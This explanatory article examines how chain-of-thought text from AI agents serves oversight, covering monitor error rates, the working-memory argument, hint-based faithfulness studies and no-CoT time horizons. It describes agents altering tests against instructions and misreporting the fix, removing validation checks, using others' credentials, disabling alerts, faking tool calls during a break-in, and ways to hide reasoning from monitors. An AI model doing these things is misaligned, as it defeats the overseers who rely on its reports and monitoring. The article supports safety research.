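# Visible reasoning by AI agents, its value for oversight and its risks

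## What is visible reasoning, and who can see it?

Visible reasoning is text that an AI model generates on the way to an answer or an action, and that a person or another system can read. Researchers call it a chain of thought, or CoT. Tekofsky (2025), in *What's your AI thinking?*, an introduction for general readers, compares it to a scratch pad on which the model writes notes to itself. Writing these notes makes models better at hard problems and also leaves a record. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and government, recommended using this record for oversight, since an automated reader can search it for signs that a model intends to misbehave.

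Someone who reads an AI agent's chain of thought may learn of a harmful or unauthorised act that the final answer leaves out. But training or observation may shape the text to suit its readers, a competitor may copy it, and a plausible passage may persuade another agent or the monitor itself. How much does reading the chain of thought help people catch misconduct, given these risks?

### Reasoning models and agents

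A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. Most such models will write out steps if a user asks them to "think step by step". Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring program rewards the attempts that end well, and the training algorithm makes whatever preceded the reward more likely. In the basic form of this method, the score depends only on the final answer. Korbak and colleagues conclude that because the intermediate text isn't scored, it can contain material that would lower the model's reward if it appeared in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) similarly describes the chain of thought as a private space where the model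 is not penalized for what it writes.

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or messages. The model writes a request to use a tool (a tool call), ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes into the text the model reads before its next step. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that people may use agents in critical national infrastructure, financial services and AI safety research, and that the possible harm grows with the agent's access and the stakes of the setting.

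### A failing software test

An invented example shows where the different texts come from. A shop's software has a function that adds sales tax to an order. A programmer has written an automated test, a short program that runs the function on a known order and compares the result with the right answer. Three items at £3.33 each with 20 per cent tax should come to £11.99, but the function returns £12.00, so the test fails. The programmer tells an agent to fix the function without changing the tests.

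The agent first writes some reasoning, in which it finds the fault. The function rounds each item to the nearest penny (£3.996 becomes £4.00) before adding the three together. Rounding once at the end would give £11.99, but the invoice page uses the same function, so it would need work as well. The agent then writes: "Quicker to change the expected value in the test to 12.00. They said not to touch the tests, but the suite will pass."

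The agent then makes the tool call, a command that replaces 11.99 with 12.00 in the test file and runs all the tests. The tool result is one line of output, "48 tests passed." The agent reports to the programmer: "I resolved the rounding problem in the tax calculation. All 48 tests now pass." The tests do pass, but the agent has not fixed the rounding problem, and the shop continues to overcharge by a penny.

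Real agents have done similar things. OpenAI uses "auditor agents", AI systems that repeatedly vary a task to look for misbehaviour by another model. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, these audits have found models that removed validation checks that blocked their progress, used other people's credentials to finish a job, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

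### Four kinds of text

Raw reasoning is the chain of thought exactly as the model generated it. In the shop's case, it includes the remark about the programmer's instruction. The model generates this reasoning before it acts and uses it as input when generating the tool call, so the reasoning can help produce the action.

A reasoning summary is a shorter version of the raw reasoning, usually written by another model and shown instead of the original. For example, a summary might read, "Traced a rounding mismatch and updated the expected total." This is true, but it omits the sentence that mattered most to the programmer. That can happen without the agent trying to hide anything, because the summarising model may keep the technical content and drop the aside.

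The agent's closing report is a different kind of text, an explanation written after the edit was made, so it cannot have helped to cause the edit. Human code reviewers mostly work from explanations of this kind. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), reporting on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, describes how an agent submits its code with its own account of what it did and why, and how reviewers then tend to accept the stated intent. When OpenAI researchers asked models follow-up questions after a task, such as whether they had done "something sketchy", monitors learned less from the answers alone than from the answers together with the reasoning behind them.

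The last kind is a message to another agent. Suppose a second agent prepares the shop's software for release, and the first one tells it, "Tax fix done and tested, safe to merge." Sending this message is itself an action, because the second agent may act on it. OpenAI tests its models for failures including "unauthorized coordination", in which an agent carries out another agent's request without approval from anyone with authority.

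Agents on long tasks also write notes that don't fit any of these descriptions neatly. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that has worked for hours condenses its earlier work into these notes and continues from them. They look like a summary for display, but the agent itself reads them, and anything they omit may be missing from its later steps too.

### The readers

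The developer's own monitor usually sees the most of an agent's reasoning. A monitor is a person or, more often, a second AI model that reads an agent's record and flags suspected misbehaviour. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports on the monitoring system that OpenAI described in October 2026. Small classifiers called activation probes first screen the model's internal numerical states, without reading any text. An AI reviewer then examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code to check the evidence.

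Even with full access to the reasoning, monitors may read it late and human reviewers may read only some of it. Help Net Security reported in June 2026 that OpenAI monitored about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, but with a delay of about 30 minutes. In that time, the altered tax test could become part of the shop's software before any monitor had read the sentence that explains it. The same report said that human reviewers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, got through roughly thirty summaries a week. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI has since introduced checks at the end of each turn for internal coding and its most advanced training runs, and is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

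Outside evaluators have only the access to a model's reasoning that its developer grants. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by the AI testing organisation METR, notes that AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors. Developers can also restrict the tools evaluators use to read the reasoning. OpenAI gave UK AISI full chains of thought for a simulated security exercise, but asked it to process them only with OpenAI's own models as a temporary restriction. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports the institute's view that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

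Users of commercial products commonly see a summary of the reasoning, or a list of the agent's steps and its final report. Some models give access to the full chain of thought. In December 2025, OpenAI chose three such models from other companies for comparison: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek R1. Whether users should see raw reasoning is disputed, and Korbak and colleagues declined to make a recommendation.

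Other agents normally receive messages and shared files, but they see an agent's reasoning only if someone builds the system to pass it along. Files alone can spread an error. Help Net Security explains that agents' code, tests and documents accumulate, and that later agents use them as a reference while reviewers use them to judge what is normal. An agent that opens the shop's test file next month will find £12.00 recorded as the correct total, without the reasoning behind it.

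The public sees selected cases. OpenAI publishes reports on misaligned AI behaviour inside the company. In one example, an agent switched off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as including monitoring notifications. Anyone with suitable hardware can also download an open model such as Kimi K2 Thinking and read every word it generates, but this doesn't show what other people's agents are writing.

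Calling an agent's reasoning visible therefore doesn't specify who can read it, which version they see, how soon they see it, or what tools they have. A model may also do part of its reasoning inside the network without writing it out, and this opaque reasoning appears in none of the texts above. Korbak and colleagues mention experimental designs that allow more of it, so that a model might not need to put any of its reasoning into words.

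### Monitorability, faithfulness and legibility

UK AISI defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The chain of thought is part of that evidence. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), describes monitors that read an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. It counts an agent as monitorable to the extent that the agent can be caught when it does something undesirable.

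OpenAI defines monitorability more widely, as the ability of a monitor to predict "properties of interest" about an agent's behaviour. The property may be harmless, such as whether the agent relied on a hint. This is useful in practice because a model that seldom misbehaves gives evaluators few chances to catch it, but they can still measure how well a monitor predicts harmless properties. OpenAI grants that nobody knows how well such results predict failures in real use. It also stresses that monitorability depends on both the monitor and the agent. A more capable monitor may extract more from the same text, and one agent's reasoning may be harder to understand than another's, so a score always applies to a particular pair of monitor and agent. Researchers sometimes use indirect measures instead. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and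 his co-authors at OpenAI (2026) measured how well models perform without any chain of thought and how far they can control its form or content on request. They call both measures imperfect proxies.

Faithfulness is narrower and means how far the written reasoning reflects the factors that actually produced the answer or action. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text. Korbak and colleagues suggest measuring it by having another language model assess how clear and coherent an agent's reasoning is. This score doesn't measure truth, so a fluent account of the rounding fault would score very well even if it never mentioned the edit to the test. A faithful chain of thought written in private shorthand, however, might be useless to a human reader.

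The tax test also shows that reasoning can be unfaithful but still monitorable. Suppose an experimenter runs the task 100 times with the words "the release goes out in an hour" added to the programmer's instruction, and 100 times without them. The agent alters the test in 60 of the runs with the deadline and 5 of the runs without it. Yet its reasoning never mentions the deadline. Each time it reads, "The expected value looks like a typo, so I'll change the test to 12.00." This is unfaithful because it omits the factor that most affected whether the agent altered the test. But the reasoning does include the plan to make the forbidden edit, so a monitor that had the programmer's instruction could flag the run before the edit took place.

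So whether unfaithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A monitor can correctly tell from this text whether the agent is about to break a rule, but an engineer who wants to know why it keeps happening will get the wrong answer, and might spend a week adding comments to the tests when the remedy was to deal with the deadline. Some of OpenAI's evaluations work like the imagined experiment. The researchers change one thing in the agent's environment and check whether a monitor can find the reason for the changed behaviour in the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought represent a model's reasoning incompletely, but hold that they can still add a layer of safety.

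### Counting a monitor's errors

Suppose a monitor reads the records of 1,000 runs of the tax task, and the agent altered the test in 50 of them. The monitor flags 40 of the 50, which are true positives. It misses the other 10, which are false negatives, so the false negative rate is 10 out of 50, or 20 per cent. It also flags 19 of the 950 runs in which the agent did nothing wrong. These are false positives, or false alarms, and their rate is 2 per cent. Even at that low rate, almost a third of the monitor's flags (19 of 59) are mistaken, because runs without a violation far outnumber runs with one.

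OpenAI plots its results using G-mean², which combines the two rates by multiplying the share of violations the monitor flags by the share of innocent runs it passes. Here that is 0.80 × 0.98, or about 0.78. A monitor that flagged nothing would score zero, and so would one that flagged every run, even though it would catch all 50 violations.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after the monitor flags something. Korbak and colleagues observe that a monitor with a high false-alarm rate can still be useful if having the model retry the step takes few resources. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sets its activation probes to accept some false alarms in order to miss fewer violations, and that it sends a random 5 per cent of the activity that passes the probes for further review, which may catch some of the violations they missed.

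Calculating a false negative rate requires knowing about all 50 violations, including the ones the monitor missed. Evaluators can know this when they staged the task or can check the outcome independently, for example by comparing the test file before and after the run. In everyday use nobody has the full list, so an absence of flags may mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed violations.

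## Does an agent have to write down the reasoning it acts on?

An agent doesn't have to write down all of its reasoning, but today's models can carry out only a limited number of steps between one written word and the next. Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring on that limit. They argue that an agent attempting something difficult must use its chain of thought as working memory, storing intermediate results there to build on later. A monitor that reads the chain of thought should therefore see part of the agent's plan.

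### The working-memory argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The most severe harms, such as sabotage or an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control, require planning over many steps.
2. Such planning requires working memory.
3. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, can carry out a long chain of dependent steps only by passing it through the text it generates.
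4. People can read that text, because models learn from human writing and tend to go on using words in the ordinary way.

The premise about transformers comes from their design. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), a transformer passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. Each layer can use what lower layers computed for the current token and all earlier ones, but lower layers can't use what higher layers compute. To return a result from the top of the stack to the bottom, the model has to write it out as a token, which it reads on its next pass.

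A hypothetical model has read the notes in twelve lockers, each of which gives the number of another locker. It must start at locker 1, follow eight notes in a row and name the locker where it ends up. The route is 1, 7, 3, 9, 2, 12, 5, 10, 4. The model has three layers, and each can follow one note per pass, so the first pass gets it from locker 1 to locker 9. If it has to answer at once, it will wrongly answer 9. If it can write first, it writes "9", starts the next pass from there and reaches 5. It then writes "5", and on the third pass it follows the last two notes to locker 4, the right answer.

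Following the route takes the model a long time because it can't choose the fifth note until it has read the fourth, not because there are many lockers. The same model could check the notes in a thousand lockers side by side and find out in one pass whether any of them mentions locker 6. Korbak and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a transformer with a chain of thought can solve problems that it couldn't solve without one. But the written record can still omit much of the work, as it did here, where the model wrote down only two of the seven lockers it passed through on the way.

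Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the worst harms need this much reasoning. In July 2025 they judged AI systems unlikely to manage a sophisticated cyberattack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, describes the model as able to find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, so the argument now has to hold for models that can do serious damage.

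### Necessity and propensity

An agent may write its plan in its chain of thought because it can't do the task without writing, which Korbak and colleagues call necessity, or because it tends to write even when it doesn't need to, which they call propensity.

The shop's agent wrote "Quicker to change the expected value in the test" out of propensity. Changing 11.99 to 12.00 takes one tool call, and a capable model could make that call without writing any reasoning. A monitor could therefore conclude very little from finding no such remark in another run. Many harmful acts, such as deleting a folder or sending a customer list to the wrong address, are this easy, and they will do more damage as people trust agents with more important work.

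An agent that tries to copy its own model files out of a company's network unnoticed has to find the files, get access to them, learn what the security software records, and change its plan whenever a step fails. If the model can't do all this within single forward passes, some of the plan has to appear in text, even if the agent is trying to hide it. A mere propensity to write reasoning down offers no such protection and may weaken under mild pressure. For example, a training penalty for long reasoning might lead a model to leave out steps it used to write.

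However, the agent only needs to write down the calculation, not its motive. It may need to note which server it has reached, but not what the copying is for, and a list of servers and file sizes could pass for a routine backup. Korbak and colleagues concede that even on hard tasks, the chain of thought might contain only harmless-looking reasoning.

Besides its chain of thought, an agent can use its tool calls, saved files and code comments as working memory, because it can read them back. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from September 2026, notes that current models sometimes reason in code comments when their chain of thought is switched off. An agent could therefore divide a hard job into easy steps and keep the intermediate results in files, where a monitor that read only the chain of thought would miss them.

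In 2025 Korbak and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the misbehaviour that monitors had caught was visible because models had to write out their reasoning (necessity) and how much because they tended to do so anyway (propensity). Both seem to have declined since. OpenAI found that Astra wrote shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often left them empty or nearly empty. Most of the lost information came back when Astra wrote more, which suggests that much of the decline came from Astra writing less.

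### Writing that people can't read

If the model with the lockers had learned to write "kettle" instead of 9 and "blue" instead of 5, it would still reach locker 4, but a reader would learn nothing about the route. The design of transformers forces some intermediate results into tokens, but it doesn't force the tokens to keep their usual meanings. Korbak and colleagues rely on models' habit, acquired from human text, of using words in their usual senses, and they warn that further training may erode it.

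UK AISI examined how readable Astra's raw reasoning was, and OpenAI published the results. The reasoning was more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5, and more of its phrases had no clear meaning, but the institute could generally follow it. Some of the odd phrases would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context. However, the institute tested only single exchanges, and it had preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of longer tasks, where agents do much of their work.

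A model might also hide its reasoning inside text that reads normally, which researchers call steganography. OpenAI tested for this by giving Astra a programming job and a secret maths problem, and telling it to hide the numerical answer in its code. The researchers chose problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it couldn't give the answer without working it out. Astra solved such problems, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions caught it every time. GPT-5.6 Sol almost completely failed some problems that it could usually solve when it had no other job.

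This is good evidence for necessity, although the monitor had an easier task than it would have in practice, because the researchers had told it to look for irrelevant maths. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That is less reassuring the more a model can do without writing anything.

### Measuring what a model can do without writing

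Researchers measure opaque reasoning by making a model answer immediately, without a chain of thought (CoT). They express the result as a no-CoT time horizon, which is the time a person would need for tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate.

UK AISI measured this horizon on problems from mathematics competitions and found it was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. Astra doesn't spend half an hour on such a problem or follow the steps a person would. It may recall a useful theorem or try several approaches at once, and so need far fewer dependent steps. UK AISI warned that Astra's estimate may be too high because the model might have seen some of the problems in training. The institute had limited time, couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and made no claim about whether the model evades monitors successfully.

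OpenAI's own tests support this. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models, including ones where it had to answer immediately with a number and so could not work through the problem in a tool call or a long answer. OpenAI says it has no current plans to offer customers this setting.

A second estimate covers a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, another forum post from September 2026, reports Astra's results on 37 sets of problems, including chess puzzles, science questions and programming. The instructions told Astra to begin its reply with the final answer, and it used no hidden reasoning tokens. It scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the sets, so these were too easy to show where its limit lay. As a result, the estimate depends heavily on how one treats the missing harder problems:

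| Treatment of the short-answer problems | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| Use the results as they stand | 2.5 hours |
| Add ten imaginary sets of longer problems and assume that Astra fails them all | About 19 minutes |
| Leave out the sets that Astra has mastered | About 9 minutes |

Overall, the post estimates a horizon of between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. That is consistent with UK AISI's figure, although it rests partly on imaginary data. An earlier study with the same problems predicted a horizon of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

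The gains were uneven. On a test of chained lookups, GPT-5.5 had scored 63 per cent without written reasoning, while Astra got everything right, even with ten lookups in a row. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, the score rose from 1 to 55 per cent, but on sudoku it rose only from 25 to 31 per cent. Across the 16 sets that still gave a usable estimate, the median horizon was only two to three minutes, though this excludes the problems that were easiest for Astra.

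*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* also shows that extra text can help a model without containing any reasoning. When the experimenter added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, Astra's score on competition maths rose from 77 per cent to about 89 per cent. The numbers hold no intermediate results, but they probably let the network compute more in parallel. The effect was smaller on most other tasks, and on one it was negative. Still, a monitor can't assume that a long text contains the reasoning the model used.

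Readers of the post disagreed about how dangerous a horizon of this length is. One argued that a person needs only a few minutes to think of harmless-looking ways to explore an escape route, and that an agent on a long task could do this repeatedly. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes isn't enough to plan a real escape or evade good monitors, but found the trend extremely concerning. They differ over whether many short stretches of opaque reasoning can add up to a long plan, which depends on where the agent keeps its results between stretches and whether a monitor can recognise them there.

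OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes the company's finding that this model is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. This could be because its reasoning is more opaque or because it has more control over what it writes.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, can run the same layers several times before it produces a token. With three loops, the three-layer model could follow up to nine notes in a single pass, so it could reach locker 4 without writing anything. Fortune (2026) described the worry that Astra would be much harder to monitor because part of its reasoning would no longer appear in words.

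Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which was released in 2023. According to Fortune, he and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping.

Looping lets a model take more dependent steps before it writes a token, but the number is still limited. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that the model must produce a token after a certain number of loops, and that it carries no more hidden information from one token to the next than an ordinary transformer does. A model that uses 32 layers twice is as deep as one that uses 64 layers once, and should be no harder to monitor. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, adds that a model that loops more may need to write fewer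 intermediate steps, but that a larger model would have the same effect.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was less reassured. He and Pachocki had both signed the 2025 paper on monitorability, and TNW (2026) noted that it was unusual for the two sides to disagree in public. Greenblatt pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. A company that wants to deepen an ordinary transformer has to train more layers, which is slow and expensive, but it might train a looped model with few loops and later run it with many.

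Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this would work with Astra. One small research model ran with up to 64 loops, but an AI-written literature survey in the forum post found that the largest looped model to date used only two. If more loops soon stop improving performance, companies have little reason to add them.

Greenblatt also asked whether Astra was an unusually large jump in opaque reasoning. UK AISI's figures suggest that it was, but they don't show that looping was the cause. Rough experiments on open models indicate that doubling a model's horizon takes about 1.3 times as many layers. At that rate, the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra would take about 2.3 times the depth. This is consistent with Pachocki's statement, since one model could have 0.8 times GPT-4's depth and the other 1.9 times. However, an extra loop probably adds less than an extra set of layers, and better training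 could have let the model do more in a pass of the same depth.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over the form of its chain of thought. The company found that this control rose together with a separate ability, how much Astra can do without a chain of thought. But Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's later study of its models from GPT-5 to Astra includes architecture among the causes of less transparent reasoning.

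### How much hidden depth is too much?

The argument over Astra would be easier to settle if researchers agreed on how much computation a model can safely do without putting it into words. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed a test for whether a model still reasons mainly in text. A model would pass if it never ran more than 100,000 operations in a row without going through words that at least some people could understand. By his count, GPT-3, an early transformer, used about 400 operations in a row for each token, so it could loop 250 times without producing readable words and still pass.

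Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI considers such limits far too loose. He asked specialists in circuit complexity, the mathematical study of what networks of a given depth can compute. They told him a limit on depth guarantees little unless it is very low, and he concluded that a depth in the hundreds is a "fake bound". Existing models perform more than a hundred operations in sequence for each token. If he is right, developers can't tell from the number of layers alone that a model is safe to monitor, and they have to test what it can do without writing down its reasoning.

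An incident in July 2026 also changed some estimates of how much hidden reasoning an agent would need to escape. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also faked tool calls, so their records contained actions that hadn't happened as shown. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* revises an earlier assumption that an agent would have to work out a complete escape plan inside its neural network. After the incident, it seemed enough for the agent to work out how to fake its tool calls, because it could then use them to do further reasoning that the monitor couldn't see.

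The author guesses that a model twice as deep as GPT-4 couldn't devise a reliable way of doing this, but that one 10 or 20 times as deep might. The author also cites Joey Yudelson's rough estimate that a model with six to eight times as many layers would be twice as good at evading monitors in SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents carry out secret side tasks. Both estimates concern depth alone, and a model that learned to do more in each pass could do as well with fewer layers.

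## Does the written reasoning match what happens inside the model?

The written reasoning often matches only part of what happens inside the model. When researchers plant a clue in a question, models sometimes use it without mentioning it in their chain of thought. Interpretability researchers, who study the numbers inside a network, have also found cases where a model describes one method and uses another. It is less clear how much this matters for oversight, since reasoning that doesn't fully match the model's internal process can still help people monitor its behavior.

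### The hint experiments

Most claims that chains of thought are unfaithful rest on one kind of test, which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran in April 2025. They took multiple-choice questions from two standard exams for AI models, MMLU (general academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science), and added one of six kinds of hint pointing to one of the options. One kind was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Another was code that seemed to come from the grading program and accepted only A.

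Nobody can directly observe why a model picks an answer, so the researchers inferred it by asking the same question with and without a hint. If a model answered C without the hint and A when the hint pointed to A, they took the hint to be the cause. They then calculated how often the chain of thought mentioned the hint in these cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 25 per cent, according to Exame, and DeepSeek R1 averaged 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just a result of brevity.

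In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the models learned to do this but mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. Exame adds that they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers. These are worse for a reader than an omission, because the reader may believe them.

### Later replications

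Both models in the 2025 study are now old, and newer ones vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. He used 498 questions and collected 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of its cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9 per cent. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

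The kind of hint mattered too. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion in 53.9 per cent of cases. The rate was lowest, at 35.5 per cent, for "consistency" hints, which make it look as though the model has already given a particular answer. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If this pattern holds more widely, an average over all hints could understate how often models report harmful hints, which matter most to a safety team.

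A user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint. Young's keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it in their answers. Answers are also much shorter than the reasoning behind them, which could explain part of the gap.

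These percentages depend on the scoring method. When Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and the gap between 25 and 39 per cent in the original experiment may be partly due to scoring.

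The test also leaves most of the data unexamined. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67 to 76 per cent of cases. Earlier work counted all of these as faithful, although many of the chains of thought never mention the cue. An agent that reads a suspicious instruction and silently ignores it has behaved well, but its overseers might still want to know that it saw the instruction.

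*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than ordinary language models do. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary prompts, where nobody has planted a hint.

Recent Claude models still follow planted hints but follow wrong ones less often, which leaves fewer cases to score. When developers show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, outside tests measure the summariser as well as the model.

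### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network makes an enormous number of calculations in parallel, and any account in ordinary sentences has to leave most of them out. In their view, a chain of thought can describe real parts of the process and still omit the hint. They were responding to work such as *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which criticized almost a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought for also treating them as a way to interpret the model.

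They first repeated the usual test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80 per cent of the chains unfaithful. In one further test on those chains, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the text must have contributed to it. The answer changed for more than 20 per cent of the chains in many settings, and for 60 per cent in one. In another test, they altered the model to "unlearn" a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

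Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a model would mention the hint if given more attempts. Suppose a model follows the hint in ten attempts at the same question and mentions it in two of them. A single random attempt has a 20 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, but a random group of four has a 67 per cent chance of including at least one mention. With the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90 per cent for a small Gemma model with 16 attempts, but stayed below 50 per cent for two Llama models. When the hint was a pattern of black squares or a line of metadata, extra attempts hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that in many cases where a model leaves out the professor, its report is incomplete rather than false. However, a monitor usually has only the one chain of thought that preceded an action, so it can't use a mention that might have appeared in another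 attempt.

Their most direct evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. It can act directly, or it can change the written reasoning, which then changes the answer. The researchers measured each route by mixing questions and chains of thought from different runs. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Question shown | Chain of thought supplied | Probability of the hinted answer |
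|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 35% |

The direct effect is 20 percentage points, and the effect through the reasoning is 25. In the real experiments with the professor hint, the effect through the reasoning was above zero for all three small models on every task, even though the chains of thought never mentioned the professor. For example, a model told that the professor favours B might write three points for B and none for C, and then choose B because of what it wrote. With the metadata hint, which gives the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger. In those cases, the chain of thought looks more like a justification for a choice the model had already made.

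So the text can help cause the answer without revealing what shaped the text. This weakens the claim that chains of thought have no effect on the answer, but the text still doesn't reveal the professor's influence, just as the tax agent's written plan didn't reveal the deadline.

The study also has technical weaknesses. An AI judge decided whether each chain mentioned the hint, but only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and got the same results. They also tested two larger models. One of them, Qwen-3-32B, behaved differently with the metadata hint, as its written reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

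### Unfaithful reasoning that still informs a reader

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), METR took the monitor's perspective and proposed treating the chain of thought as a tool that a model uses for difficult work, much as Korbak and colleagues had in their working-memory argument. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without any difficult work, so METR tested whether models would reveal more when the hint was harder to understand.

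The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, a note about a software change gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. They estimated how well each model could solve each clue without a chain of thought, and called a clue "trivial" if the model was at least 99 per cent confident of the solution. They also checked three of Anthropic's clues, and all three were trivial for every model they tested.

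METR also fixed a flaw in Anthropic's method. With four options, a model can choose the hinted answer by guessing. METR used maths problems whose answers were whole numbers, and kept only those that the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then solved a problem when given a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

METR scored the results by two standards. Under strict faithfulness, the model must acknowledge that it used the clue. Under relaxed faithfulness, it only has to show the main steps of its reasoning. For instance, a model given the clue "7 + 8 * 2" might write that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then add 7 to get 23. This fails the strict standard because the model lies about the source of the calculation, but it passes the relaxed one because a reader can follow the steps.

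The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even on hard clues, but almost never failed by the relaxed one. Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, METR found only three where it plausibly hid both the steps and the clue.

METR then gave the chains to a second model, OpenAI's o3, without the clue or the original prompt, and asked it to judge whether the first model had really solved the problem. o3 caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the others. It did about as well on trivial clues, even though the models often didn't mention them, since a correct answer with no working to support it is suspicious.

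This is strong evidence that a reader can detect a shortcut from an unfaithful text, at least under favourable conditions. The detector knew exactly what to look for. The innocent runs used problems that the model could sometimes solve, while the others used problems that were too hard for it, which may have helped the detector. METR also had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues often enough, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85 per cent of the time. Using a clue in a maths problem is also only a stand-in for harmful planning, because a reader can notice a missing proof in a maths problem but would have no such gap to notice if an agent deleted a customer's files.

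### Tracing a computation with attribution graphs

In hint tests, researchers infer what happened inside a model from changes in its answers. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a more direct method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They drew attribution graphs, which are partial maps of the steps between a prompt and the next word.

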